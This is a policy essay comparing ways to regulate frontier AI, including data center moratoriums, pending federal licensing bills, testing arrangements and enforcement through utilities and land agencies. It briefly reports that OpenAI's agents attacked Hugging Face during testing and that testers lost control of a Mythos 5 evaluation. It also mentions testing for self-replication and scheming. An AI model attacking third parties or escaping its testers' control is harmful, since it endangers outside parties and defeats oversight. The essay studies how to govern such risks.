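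A deal on electricity bills would therefore probably split the coalition before any safety law passed. Safety advocates could reduce that risk by getting a safety provision into the same legislation as the electricity guarantees, while their allies still need their votes. But safety advocates have few votes to offer, which is why some of them wanted this coalition.

### Why AI safety advocates disagree

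PauseAI, which campaigns to halt frontier AI development, argues in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* that policymakers "face no political constituency that cares about existential risk". The group recalls a member of the European Parliament who agreed with it but said she could not act without public support. The movement against data centers already has the public support that PauseAI lacks.

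Another reader of Asterisk defended the Sanders bill, arguing that people who join a campaign because of their electricity costs might learn about AI risk from allies who take those costs seriously, and that the next version of the bill could contain better safety rules. The reader compared this alliance to the movement for more housing, in which developers, socialists and libertarians work together despite disliking one another.

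The LessWrong post argues that the alliance could hurt AI safety instead. It disputes many of the environmental arguments against data centers and warns that opponents might dismiss later, more serious proposals as left-wing environmentalism presented as AI safety. It favors an international treaty banning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, with inspectors monitoring data centers to verify compliance. But it acknowledges that the bill could help, either by making the idea of a pause respectable even if the bill doesn't pass, or by delaying the biggest decisions until a better administration takes office.

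Only part of that warning has come true since March. Moratoriums did not become a purely left-wing cause. Besides Hawley, Senator Roger Marshall of Kansas has said he would support local ones, and Representative Nancy Mace has backed a pause in South Carolina. But these Republicans joined mostly to protect their constituents from higher bills and other local harms, so the cause spread to both parties without its safety demands.

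Other critics want more regulation but doubt that a halt would deliver it. Nicol Turner Lee and Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, made that point in the title of their July article, *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*, which discusses the need to hold companies accountable. From the left, Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026) calls blocking data centers a tempting shortcut that won't produce democratic control of AI. Purser asks what lawmakers would do with the time a halt would give them. He would rather have Congress protect employees who report dangers and fund a stronger AI safety institute that can require developers to submit to evaluations.

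Supporters can fairly argue that a deadline might help, since Congress passed very little in the years without a moratorium. But a pause helps lawmakers only if someone uses it to study the right problem. New York's study may well tell the state how to share the cost of new power lines, but the officials writing it have no instructions to examine the AI systems trained in the data centers those lines would serve.

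## What would a dedicated AI licensing authority do better or worse?

Congress could require developers to get licenses for their models instead of regulating data centers. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and revoke the licenses of companies that broke its safety standards. Two months later, the paper *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) argued that dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is on sale, and that a leaked or published model spreads quickly. Rules that apply only after release would therefore often come too late. The paper proposed safety standards, registration of frontier projects, and a regulator that might license the release of a model or even its training.

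Critics doubted that anyone could run such a system. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Neel Guha and colleagues (2023) pointed out that officials would have to decide which models need a license and what a model must do to earn one, though neither question had a settled technical answer. They also worried that licenses would reduce competition. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued the same year that licensing was neither feasible nor effective. They reasoned that as training gets cheaper, more people would be able to build a given model, and the government would eventually have to monitor computers everywhere. They also argued that if only a few licensed models survived, a flaw in one would affect everyone who relied on it.

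For a while the politics favored the critics. California's SB 1047 would have created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee development (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025), but Governor Newsom vetoed it. State bills then moved away from liability and toward transparency (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Even Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked Congress in 2025 mainly for disclosure of tests and safety plans (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) dates the change in Washington to April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and officials who had dismissed such risks began to take them seriously. That summer OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a real example of a danger for which Anderljung and colleagues had only theoretical arguments.

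Narayanan and Kapoor were right about falling costs, since some frontier models have been trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. But very few companies make the newest and most capable models. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, counts roughly five frontier labs in the United States. A regulator can keep track of five companies, even if it could never track everyone able to copy their work two years later.

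### Three proposals in Congress

In early December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). None would override stronger state laws.

In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would have let the federal government block unsafe models but also overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Two days after that news, a coalition including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund wrote to the Senate's leaders. The letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), asked for a federal minimum that states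 could exceed, mandatory independent audits, and binding standards written by the government instead of the companies.

The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan House bill, H.R. 9925 (Restrepo 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*). Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four cosponsors on July 23, seven weeks after releasing the much longer draft it came from (*Congress Moves at Tech Pace*). The July text set a threshold of 10^26 operations and targeted catastrophic risks, defined as those involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage (U.S. House of Representatives, *The FRONTIER Act*).

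Under that version of the bill, a developer would have hired a licensed private auditor, called an independent verification organization, and reported serious incidents to the government. In an emergency, the government could have suspended a model's development or deployment. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praised this power, while Americans for Responsible Innovation complained that the bill still let developers decide whether to release a dangerous model. Both descriptions are accurate, because the decision would normally have been the developer's unless the government stepped in.

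Trahan has since revised the bill, which no longer overrides stronger state laws. But it is still the least prescriptive of the three and contains no binding federal safety standards, so an auditor could find serious weaknesses in a model that had broken no federal standard. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, though Trahan says the two are still talking.

**The MONITOR Act** comes closest to what Altman asked for. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced it on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. Developers would need the government's approval to release an advanced model, and independent verification organizations would do the testing, as under FRONTIER. Schiff had written in September that one of the most promising ideas was to put "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies (Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford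 to Sit on its Hands*).

Whether a developer needs approval or only risks a block matters most when the regulator is slow. If a developer may release a model unless someone objects, an overworked regulator lets models through. Under MONITOR, a model stays off the market while its application goes unanswered, so the delay hurts the developer. That protects the public better, but it gives every developer a reason to lobby for quick approvals.

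The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Democrats Don Beyer of Virginia and Sara Jacobs of California and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies released them or used them internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Companies that broke the rules would face civil penalties, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). They would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties, so Hugging Face could bring a claim if the July attack happened again.

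| Proposal | Sponsors | Who tests | How the government can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Trahan | Independent verification organizations | Commerce can block it; no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff | Independent verification organizations | The developer needs approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy | Government evaluators inside the company | The model must meet federal standards; the Commerce secretary can block release or order an emergency halt |

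### What SAFE would add

Testing before internal use would close a large gap. A company can run a new model on its own research for months before selling it, and a rule that begins at release doesn't cover that period. SAFE would legally require developers to give public employees the access that METR's staff now have at Anthropic.

Testing can go wrong, though, as it did when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Evaluators working inside OpenAI might have noticed the problem sooner than outsiders who arrived weeks later. But they would also run dangerous tests of their own, and the British government's testers lost control of one such test with Mythos 5.

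Under SAFE, CAISI could also require a company to set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or limits on what it puts into development. It could require specified levels of meaningful human oversight too. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research, in which AI systems build their successors with no people directing the work.

Limits on inputs would be easier to check than limits on capabilities, because companies record how much computing they use. But input limits would allow more progress than they seem to. If a company could only double its training compute in a year, but better algorithms tripled what each operation achieved, the result would be equivalent to six times the compute. Limits on capabilities would avoid this problem, but officials would need an agreed way to measure capabilities, and senior scientists at Anthropic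 and OpenAI are still arguing about which measurements to use. The oversight rule may prove the most workable, because an on-site evaluator can see whether a person reviews an AI agent's experiments before they run.

Some people in the industry support this. In a July statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, asked the US government to back an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The Office of Rep. George Whitesides cites the statement in support of a milder bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which would have CAISI track AI systems' ability to improve themselves. Tracking would at least produce the measurements needed for any later limit.

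The weakest part of SAFE is its timetable. The Commerce secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months, which means January 2029 if the president signed the bill in July 2027. By then, at the recent pace of growth, the largest AI campus would have about six times the computing power it had when the bill became law.

Some delay is reasonable, because CAISI would have to hire evaluators and write standards that can survive a court challenge. But during those 18 months, the secretary could stop models with few published standards to guide the decision. That is uncomfortably close to what happened in June 2026, though this time the secretary would have a clear law behind the order. Congress could reduce this problem by starting the embedded evaluations before the standards are ready, since the evaluators could report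 problems without enforcing anything.

### A testing program in the Energy Department

An older bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), would have the Department of Energy evaluate AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, unveiled it in September 2025, according to Captain Compliance's *Congress's AI Evaluation Act*. ObjectSecurity, a software security company, says developers could not deploy a model above that threshold without complying with the department's evaluation program, and violations would cost at least $1 million a day.

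That comes to $365 million a year, almost three-quarters of the $500 million in revenue at which state laws classify a developer as "large". California's maximum penalty is far lower, at $1 million per violation. The richest developers might still be able to afford the fine for a while, so the ban on deployment would probably matter more to them.

S. 2938 also suggests an answer to Guha and colleagues' complaint that nobody knows what a license should require, which is to give Congress evidence before it writes the permanent rules. According to the U.S. Senate text, the department would test models for risks such as weaponization, self-replication and scheming, then use the results to recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements in a plan sent to Congress.

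The reason for choosing the Energy Department is its technical expertise and has little to do with electricity. The Office of Sen. Ben Ray Luján's *TEST AI Act One Pager* (2023), which summarizes a different bill, argued that the department has the strongest technical expertise in AI of any federal agency through its national laboratories. Some of those laboratories design nuclear weapons, so they already have powerful computers, secure buildings, and scientists with the clearances needed to test whether a model can help someone build a bomb. In 2025 the department's National Nuclear Security Administration worked with Anthropic on a classifier that detects dangerous nuclear questions.

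S. 2938 is a poor precedent for enforcing AI safety rules through existing energy regulators, because Congress would be assigning the work openly, with a budget and a written duty. The bill shows that an energy agency can be a sensible choice when legislators pick it for the right skills, but a state utility commission has none of those skills.

But the department has its own conflict of interest. It has offered federal land for AI data centers and pushed to get power to large customers faster. Moving the regulator out of Commerce would not be enough to free it from an agency that wants more AI.

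### Licenses and competition

A licensing requirement can protect companies that already have a license from new competitors. If compliance cost a developer $50 million a year, that would be about 0.1% of the cost of a $44 billion campus, but half of a start-up's $100 million budget. The large developer can also keep selling last year's model while it waits for approval of a new one, whereas a start-up waiting for approval of its only product may run out of money.

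Legislators can fix the first problem by charging only companies that spend like frontier developers. The July version of the FRONTIER Act tied coverage partly to large research and development spending, which would spare smaller firms (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). Delay is harder to fix. A deadline for each decision would help if Congress funds enough staff to meet it. Otherwise, rushed reviewers will tend to approve everything or refuse whatever is unfamiliar.

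The evidence is mixed for the theory that large companies want licenses to keep out rivals. Altman asked for licenses in 2023, and OpenAI's June 2026 policy blueprint included a government check before release. Anthropic could afford a license just as easily, but in October it circulated a weaker draft federal bill. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) judges the bill much weaker than FRONTIER and says it would arguably make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is now. Developers may instead support whichever rules they helped to write, and the September coalition had good reason to insist that the government set the standards.

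Narayanan and Kapoor's worry that licensing would increase dependence on a few models deserves more weight than it usually gets. But the high cost of frontier training has already concentrated the market without licensing. A law that applied only to the few frontier companies would leave smaller developers free to offer alternatives.

Neither licensing nor infrastructure rules can do much about a capable model that a foreign company publishes for anyone to download. An American regulator could forbid businesses from selling access to it, but people would keep their copies. The benefit of licensing is smaller than people might expect from the name. It slows the most capable models and gives others time to prepare for the copies.

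### Who should do the testing?

S. 2938 shows how quickly a numerical threshold in a law can become outdated. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer operations to train than the bill's threshold of 10^26, so the Energy Department's program would not have covered them. A law could instead cover every advanced model from any company that spends enough on AI research. This would include efficient models from rich developers, but a small company that found a much cheaper method would still be exempt until somebody changed the rule.

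Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, thinks fixed rules are the wrong approach. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, he called for a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes, because the technology changes faster than any law can. Private verifiers can hire quickly, match AI companies' salaries, and change their tests every month. By relying on them, the government could also avoid building a large laboratory.

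AI auditors have only about five possible clients, so it is risky for them to anger one. A developer that dislikes a strict auditor can also look for a more lenient one. Credit-rating agencies had a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own mortgage securities and many of those securities got top grades they didn't deserve. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) points out that AI safety claims still depend on evaluations that companies run themselves or on outsiders they choose. It proposes a clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators, so that they depend less on the companies they assess.

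With so few frontier labs, government testers may be a better choice than private ones. The Institute for Security and Technology makes this point about OpenAI's blueprint, which assumed a new industry of private assessors, and suggests that government-run assessment could be faster and more independent. SAFE takes the government-run approach. Private firms would make more sense if dozens of developers reached the frontier, and a government team could train and check those firms in the meantime.

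SAFE's liability rule is useful because any tester will miss things. A developer that would have to pay for the resulting harm has a reason to look for problems the government's tests don't cover. For the same reason, a license should not protect a developer from lawsuits. If approval ended liability, developers would aim only to pass the test, and the test would have to be much better than any available today.

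### Staff and starting time

The effectiveness of a rule that every model must pass a test depends on the office that runs the test. The Institute for Security and Technology wrote that OpenAI's proposed check would bind "in proportion to CAISI’s capacity". CAISI has earned a good reputation on little money. In 2025, the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* called CAISI's funding precarious, put its budget at roughly a tenth of its British counterpart's, and mentioned reports that its parent institute's offices were "crumbling".

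Funding a dedicated authority is the easier part. The Food and Drug Administration has charged drug companies for reviewing their products since 1992, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget from the companies it licenses. Five frontier developers could pay for several hundred AI specialists with little effect on their finances. But an agency that depends on fees may come to see the companies as customers who deserve quick service. Congress can reduce that risk by setting the fee in law and requiring payment whether or not the agency approves anything.

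Recruiting will take longer. A new evaluator needs a security clearance, and the people who understand frontier models best can earn far more at the labs. A licensing authority would probably have to start with a small team covering the most advanced models and the most severe dangers, and expand from there.

Private auditing would not start any faster. Americans for Responsible Innovation predicted that the auditing market in the July version of FRONTIER would take years to set up. The bill's limits on state law would have applied immediately, so the country could have spent those years with neither working federal audits nor the state rules they replaced. The December proposals largely remove this objection by leaving stronger state laws in place, so New York's office and Illinois's audit requirement could continue while a federal authority was being set up.

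A much simpler bill could take effect sooner. In July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed requiring AI companies to be able to shut their systems down and letting the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies (Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026)). Lieu's office said that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic's models in June. A shutdown power needs far fewer employees than a testing program, but without such a program officials would lack the information to recognize an emergency.

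### Who signs the approval?

All three December proposals would give the power to stop a model to the Commerce Department, whose secretary serves at the president's pleasure. Hashim and colleagues describe MONITOR as in effect formalizing the Trump administration's current approach, which critics of that approach would see as a serious flaw. The administration has already clashed with Anthropic over military guardrails and withdrawn the company's models from sale. A president who could hold up any company's next model could ask for concessions in return for its release, including friendlier answers to political questions.

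Secrecy would make such a bargain hard to detect. In September 2026 federal agencies faced a lawsuit over how little they had disclosed about their tests of frontier models, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy criticized the testing framework (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). Officials have a fair reason to withhold details that would help attackers defeat a model's safeguards, but no similar reason to hide the general standard a model must meet or how many models have failed it.

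Congress has sometimes protected regulators by limiting the president's power to fire them. That protection has become less dependable since 2020, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Seila Law v. CFPB* that the president could remove the sole head of a consumer agency at will. In September, Senator Sanders proposed a Cabinet-level Department of AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence (Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). AI safety would have its own department, but the secretary would answer to the president as directly as the Commerce secretary does.

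Procedural rules protect licensing decisions from political interference better than the agency's place in government does. A licensing law could require published standards, written reasons and a right of appeal. It could also set a fixed date for each decision and require that the testers' conclusions go to Congress before the secretary can edit them. A president could still interfere, but would have to overrule named scientists in writing. Jacobs's office promises strong due process in SAFE, and Anthropic's experience in June makes that the most important part of the final text.

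State and local control of energy and land has an advantage over a single licensing office in Washington, because one president would find it much harder to direct hundreds of boards and commissions. A hostile governor can do similar damage within one state, but a developer can build in another, whereas the Commerce Department's licensing decisions would apply in every state.

### Getting a law past the president

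Like the moratorium bill, all these proposals will have to start again in the new Congress in January 2027. The recent record is not encouraging. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that House committees approved 11 AI bills in the summer of 2026, and that none had reached the floor by September 17.

The Democratic majorities elected in November should make it easier to find votes for a licensing authority, but opponents in the Senate can usually require 60 votes to advance a bill. President Trump, whose June order disclaimed mandatory licensing, could then veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes, and SAFE has one Republican sponsor.

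A veto isn't certain. The same administration shut off two models by letter, then signed an accord with six companies and considered giving the accord legal force. It might accept a law that gave Commerce clearer powers, particularly after another incident, and sponsors could attach the law to a defense bill that the president wants to sign. But the version he is most likely to sign may also leave the most discretion with the secretary. Supporters would have to decide how much due process to give up for speed.

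A state legislature could create its own AI licensing authority without waiting for the federal government. This would go further than California's SB 1047, whose board would have overseen developers without licensing them. If California required a license to sell models in the state, any large developer would find it hard to ignore. The state would still need a governor willing to sign the law and a Congress that didn't preempt it. The usual argument for infrastructure regulators is that they let states act while the federal government is deadlocked, but a state AI agency would have the same advantage.

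The table compares scores for the kind of licensing authority now before Congress with scores for the infrastructure regulators. The authority's scores are partly predictions because it doesn't exist, while planning boards and utility commissions can be judged on their long records.

| Criterion | AI licensing authority | Infrastructure regulators |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Strong: a license follows the developer and model to any site, though it can't recall foreign models that people have downloaded | Weak: a permit covers one site and misses most of the chips already running |
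| Timing | Strong: it can test a finished model, then act again when the model changes; SAFE would also cover internal use | Mixed: they decide before the computing power exists, but often years before anyone knows which models it will train |
| Expertise | Fair: CAISI and the national laboratories have real skills but need many more people | Weak: they have almost nobody who can evaluate a frontier model |
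| Independence | Fair: presidents and a few rich developers would press a single office | Weak on AI safety: many officials and utilities want the investment, though no president controls them all |
| Accountability | Fair: it would answer to the whole country, but secret tests could hide bad decisions | Mixed: hearings are often public, but most of the people at risk live elsewhere and have no vote |
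| Speed of adoption | Weak: it needs a new law, and most of SAFE would start 18 months after that | Mixed: a governor can pause permits in a day, but conditions on AI models would probably need a new law too |

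## Could infrastructure agencies enforce decisions made by an AI authority?

Lawmakers could also combine the two approaches. An AI authority would decide which developers meet its safety rules, and a utility or land agency would refuse to serve anyone without the authority's certificate. American agencies already divide the work this way for undersea cables and water pollution.

### How security agencies put terms into cable licenses

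The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses undersea cables that land in the United States. Because it does not specialize in foreign espionage, it refers applications that may pose foreign security risks to a committee of the Justice, Defense and Homeland Security departments, known informally as Team Telecom.

An April 2020 executive order sets the committee's procedure. The director of national intelligence writes a threat assessment for each application. The committee has 120 days for a first review, and 90 more if its standard safeguards can't deal with the risk. It can then raise no objection, recommend that the FCC refuse the license, or recommend granting it on condition that the company keeps certain promises. The law firm Pillsbury warns that a company that breaks one of these promises can lose its authorization. The committee can also vote to review a license the FCC has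 already granted.

The Pacific Light cable shows the system working. Google and Facebook, now Meta, planned to use it to connect the United States with Hong Kong, Taiwan and the Philippines. In June 2020 Team Telecom recommended that the FCC refuse the Hong Kong link, and the applicants withdrew. Google and Meta applied again without Hong Kong. They agreed to assess the risk to sensitive data every year and to restrict access by the cable's Hong Kong-based part-owner, according to the Justice Department's *Team Telecom Recommends FCC Grant Google and Meta Licenses for Undersea Cable*. Two of the world's richest companies gave up part of an expensive project, and the FCC did not need its own expertise on Chinese intelligence.

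Team Telecom did much worse with Marlink, a satellite operator. After a 2022 review, Marlink promised to notify the Justice Department before giving any foreign employee access to its US systems or customer data. It failed to submit at least 186 employees for vetting. In January 2026 Marlink settled for $175,000, or about $940 per employee, and agreed to a compliance plan. The FCC (2026) called this its first enforcement of a Team Telecom agreement. Weak monitoring is a more likely reason for the lack of earlier cases than perfect compliance by every other company. Under the 2020 order, the committee must monitor compliance "in a manner that does not unduly constrain Committee resources". An AI authority that accepted promises about model weights would need enough inspectors to detect violations like Marlink's.

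### State certificates for federal permits

Under section 401 of the Clean Water Act, a state makes the expert judgment and a federal agency enforces it. Before a company can get a federal permit for a project that may discharge into navigable waters, it must get a water-quality certificate from the state. The state can grant the certificate with or without conditions, refuse it, or waive the requirement.

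Harvard EELP's *Section 401 Water Quality Certification* explains that federal agencies can't permit a project once the state has denied it a water quality certificate. Team Telecom, by contrast, can only make recommendations. The state's conditions become part of the federal permit, as the law firm Reed Smith notes, so the federal agency doesn't have to write its own version.

The long dispute over section 401 of the Clean Water Act is about what a state may consider when it reviews a project. In 1994 the Supreme Court let Washington State require a minimum river flow, rejecting the developer's argument that the law covered only water quality, not quantity. EPA narrowed the states' review in 2020, widened it in 2023, and in January 2026 proposed to limit it to the discharge itself. An AI law would likewise need to specify whether a certificate covers only the training planned for one campus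 or the developer's conduct everywhere. The broader version is more useful, because a developer that hides incidents at one site will probably hide them at others.

### Executive Order 14141

In his last week in office, President Biden signed Executive Order 14141 (January 14, 2025), which offered developers federal land for AI data centers and attached security and testing duties to the leases. As the landlord, the government could impose these duties without a new AI law.

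The order directed the Defense and Energy departments to each look for at least three sites by the end of February, invite bids by the end of March and announce winners by June 30. The winners would aim to start building by January 2026 and reach full capacity by the end of 2027. Bidders had to describe the frontier training they planned for the site and how they would secure it. According to the text in the Federal Register's *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), the leases would have required the companies that owned or operated the data centers to:

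- follow federal standards for cyber, supply-chain and physical security, including for model weights;
- sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, to help it evaluate models for national security and other significant risks;
- report who was investing in the site and its models, and limit the role of anyone the departments objected to on national security grounds;
- take part in regular assessments of the models' effects on national security, and offer the government access to them for national security work at market rates or better.

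Some of the drafting was good. The order defined frontier training by comparison with the best models of the day, in either performance or the amount of computing used, so it would have covered an efficient model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. The testing agreement applied to any model "developed, acquired, modified, run, or stored at the site", which would include a tenant's models.

But the owner or operator had to sign the agreement, and a landlord may have no power to hand over its tenant's model. The order also set no standard for models to meet and didn't let the institute stop a training run. The departments could leave out any of these terms that they decided didn't serve national security or the public interest.

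The duties in Executive Order 14141 never bound any developer, because no lease was signed. President Trump left the order in force when he took office. In April 2025, when the Energy Department should already have been inviting bids, it listed 16 possible sites and asked companies for information. It had chosen no winners by the June 30 deadline.

On July 23, 2025, Trump replaced Biden's order, 14141, with one whose stated aim was to ease regulatory burdens (Federal Register, 2025). The new order launched an effort to support large data center projects with loans, grants, tax incentives and purchase agreements, and promised faster federal reviews. It favored gas, coal and nuclear power, while Biden's order had required new clean power to match each data center's use hour by hour. On July 24, the Energy Department picked four of its 16 sites for data centers. Developers might still get federal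 land, but they no longer had to open their models to testing in return.

A president can create lease conditions without Congress, and the next president can remove them just as easily. Terms in a signed lease would have been harder to undo, so the missed deadlines probably mattered as much as the revocation.

### Faster permits in return for security

The Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants the United States to build faster, argued in early 2025 that Executive Order 14141 did too little to speed up permits and that its security rules were too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing models. It proposed "Special Compute Zones" for campuses of at least 5 gigawatts. The government would expedite permits and help finance power plants, and developers would have to defend their models against the most sophisticated attackers.

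IFP argues that competition leads every lab to spend too little on security, because a lab that spends heavily may fall behind one that doesn't. Faster access to power would compensate labs that spend more.

Speed is worth a great deal to a developer. IFP estimated that an H100 and its share of the data center cost about $11,250 a year when spread over four years, compared with roughly $550 a year for its electricity. If a $44 billion campus lost value at the same rate, each month a finished campus waited for power would cost over $900 million. That estimate is somewhat too high because buildings outlast chips, but a developer would still accept many inspections to save a month.

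IFP lists existing standards that developers could follow, such as the Pentagon's highest cybersecurity level for contractors. It concedes that these wouldn't stop the best attackers, so it also wants government hackers to test the sites and agencies to screen staff. Nearly all of these measures address theft and sabotage. A company could guard its weights perfectly and still train a model that it can't control, so a deal meant to cover loss of control would also need model evaluations like those in Executive Order 14141.

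Since July 2025, though, the federal government has offered much of its half of the bargain without asking for anything in return. FOX 4's *Roy files legislation to track data center water, power use* reports that data centers needing more than 100 MW can apply for accelerated federal permits. A developer has little reason to make concessions for help it can get without them. The government would have to withdraw that help or offer something else, such as an earlier place in the queue for a grid connection.

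OpenAI has proposed economic zones that trade quicker approvals for commitments to local communities, according to Goetzel, who writes for the Harvard Kennedy School. Like the Saline settlement, such deals would probably bring local benefits rather than safety commitments, so the AI authority would need to write the safety terms itself.

### A 1-gigawatt campus, step by step

Suppose Congress has created an AI authority that can issue certificates, and a landlord plans a 1,000 MW data center campus. A frontier developer will rent 700 MW for training and research, and a cloud company will use the other 300 MW for ordinary customers, including hospitals and banks.

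Congress couldn't order state utility commissions to check the AI authority's certificates, because the Supreme Court held in *Printz v. United States* (1997) that the federal government can't force state officials to run a federal program. But Congress can put the duty on companies by forbidding landlords to host frontier training, and utilities to power it, without a certificate. Congress can also ask state commissions to consider adopting their own rule, as the Ratepayer Protection Act, which the House passed 417 to 3 in September, does for the cost of grid upgrades.

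The process could then run as follows:

1. The landlord notifies the AI authority on the day it applies for power. The utility sends the authority its own copy of the application, so a landlord can't quietly skip this step.
2. The authority finds out who will use the chips. It checks the landlord's security, and the developer's license, test results and past incidents. For the cloud company, it only confirms that no frontier training is planned.
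3. The authority decides within 120 days of receiving everything on a published list, with one possible extension of 60 days. The landlord can build in the meantime at its own risk.
4. The utility adds a term to its contract: it will power the developer's halls only while the landlord and the developer both hold valid certificates. Its staff look them up in a public register.
5. If the authority finds a serious breach, it suspends the developer's certificate in writing, saying which work must stop and what would end the suspension. The developer halts that work. If it refuses, the landlord cuts off its access to the chips.
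6. If both companies refuse, the authority asks a federal judge to order the utility to disconnect the developer's halls. The order also covers the backup generators.
7. The developer can appeal a refusal or suspension to a federal court on a fast schedule. A suspension ends after 30 days unless a judge extends it. Nobody can sue the utility for obeying.

Even with the extension, the authority would finish within six months. The largest campuses take well over a year to build, so the certificate need not delay the opening of a campus whose owner applies on time.

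In this design, the utility's staff would never judge a model and would rarely do more than look up a name. The authority could fine the developer or take it to court without them, so the utility's main contribution is to stop a large campus from opening unnoticed. A request for 1,000 MW would be hard for a utility to overlook. The FCC has had trouble with facilities opening without its authorization. A cable station in Colombia began operating in September 2021 and one in Costa Rica in November 2022, but the companies didn't seek FCC authorization until 2023, according to an FCC release that Broadband Communities reposted.

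Enforcement through infrastructure agencies could overlook a campus that generates its own power, and xAI started its turbines in Memphis before it had a permit for them. A check that applied only to giant campuses would also miss a 46 MW site, which can complete a training run of 10^26 operations in three months.

### A new tenant moves in

Three years later, the developer leaves and a rival takes over its 700 MW. The developer's certificate should end with its lease so that the rival can't inherit the approval, and the landlord should have to look up the rival's own certificate before handing over the halls. A rival that the authority has already approved could move in the same day.

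The cloud company's 300 MW is harder to control because the rival could rent chips there by the hour, perhaps through a subsidiary. Undersea cables have a similar weakness. In August, FDD (2026), a national security think tank, warned that the FCC's new blanket license for the equipment at the end of a cable leaves other users of that equipment outside the strict security standards. The FCC may not know who those users are.

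An AI law could make cloud companies report any customer that rents enough chips to perform 10^25 operations in 90 days (roughly 5 MW of H100s). Marlink's case suggests that the authority would need to check some of these reports against leases and bills.

### Campuses that are already running

A check made at connection would not cover campuses that are already connected. A state commission could try to add the condition to an existing power contract, but the customer at Saline has a contract for at least 19 years and would have good reason to sue.

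The FCC's blanket license is a better model here, despite its gaps. The agency's draft rule, *Accelerating Submarine Cable Deployment* (2026), automatically gave most current owners of the equipment a license with conditions, so nobody had to switch anything off while waiting for approval. Congress could likewise give every existing campus a provisional certificate. The operator would have to name its large tenants within, say, 90 days, and the authority would then review the campuses one by one, starting with those that host frontier developers.

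Enforcement would rest on a duty that Congress places directly on operators, with little help from energy regulators. The utility would have a further role only if an operator ignored an order.

### If the authority never answers

Under section 401, a state that doesn't act within a year waives its right to refuse certification. States have tried to get around the limit by asking applicants to withdraw and resubmit their requests to restart the one-year period. New York refused to certify the Constitution gas pipeline in 2016, after its developer had withdrawn and resubmitted its request. In 2019 FERC ruled that the state had waived its right to refuse by waiting too long. FERC relied on a federal appeals court's decision against California and Oregon in a similar dispute over dams on the Klamath River. EPA's 2026 proposal would forbid states to ask for resubmissions, according to Mondaq.

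Team Telecom has the opposite problem, because its 120-day review begins only when the chair decides that the applicant has answered every question. The order doesn't limit the questions, so the law firm HWG (2020) warned that the committee could keep asking them for months or years before the review began. To prevent this, the worked design uses a published list of documents.

Congress would still have to decide what happens when the AI authority doesn't respond. If silence counts as approval, a president who dislikes AI rules can defeat them by leaving the authority without staff. If it counts as refusal, the president can punish a disfavored company by having the authority never answer it.

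A better rule would let the landlord open the site and the cloud company serve its customers after the deadline, but the developer couldn't begin frontier training there until the authority decided or a judge ordered it to decide within two weeks. A developer that already held a valid certificate for another site could start at once. Without the judge's deadline, the authority could still in effect refuse a new developer by not deciding.

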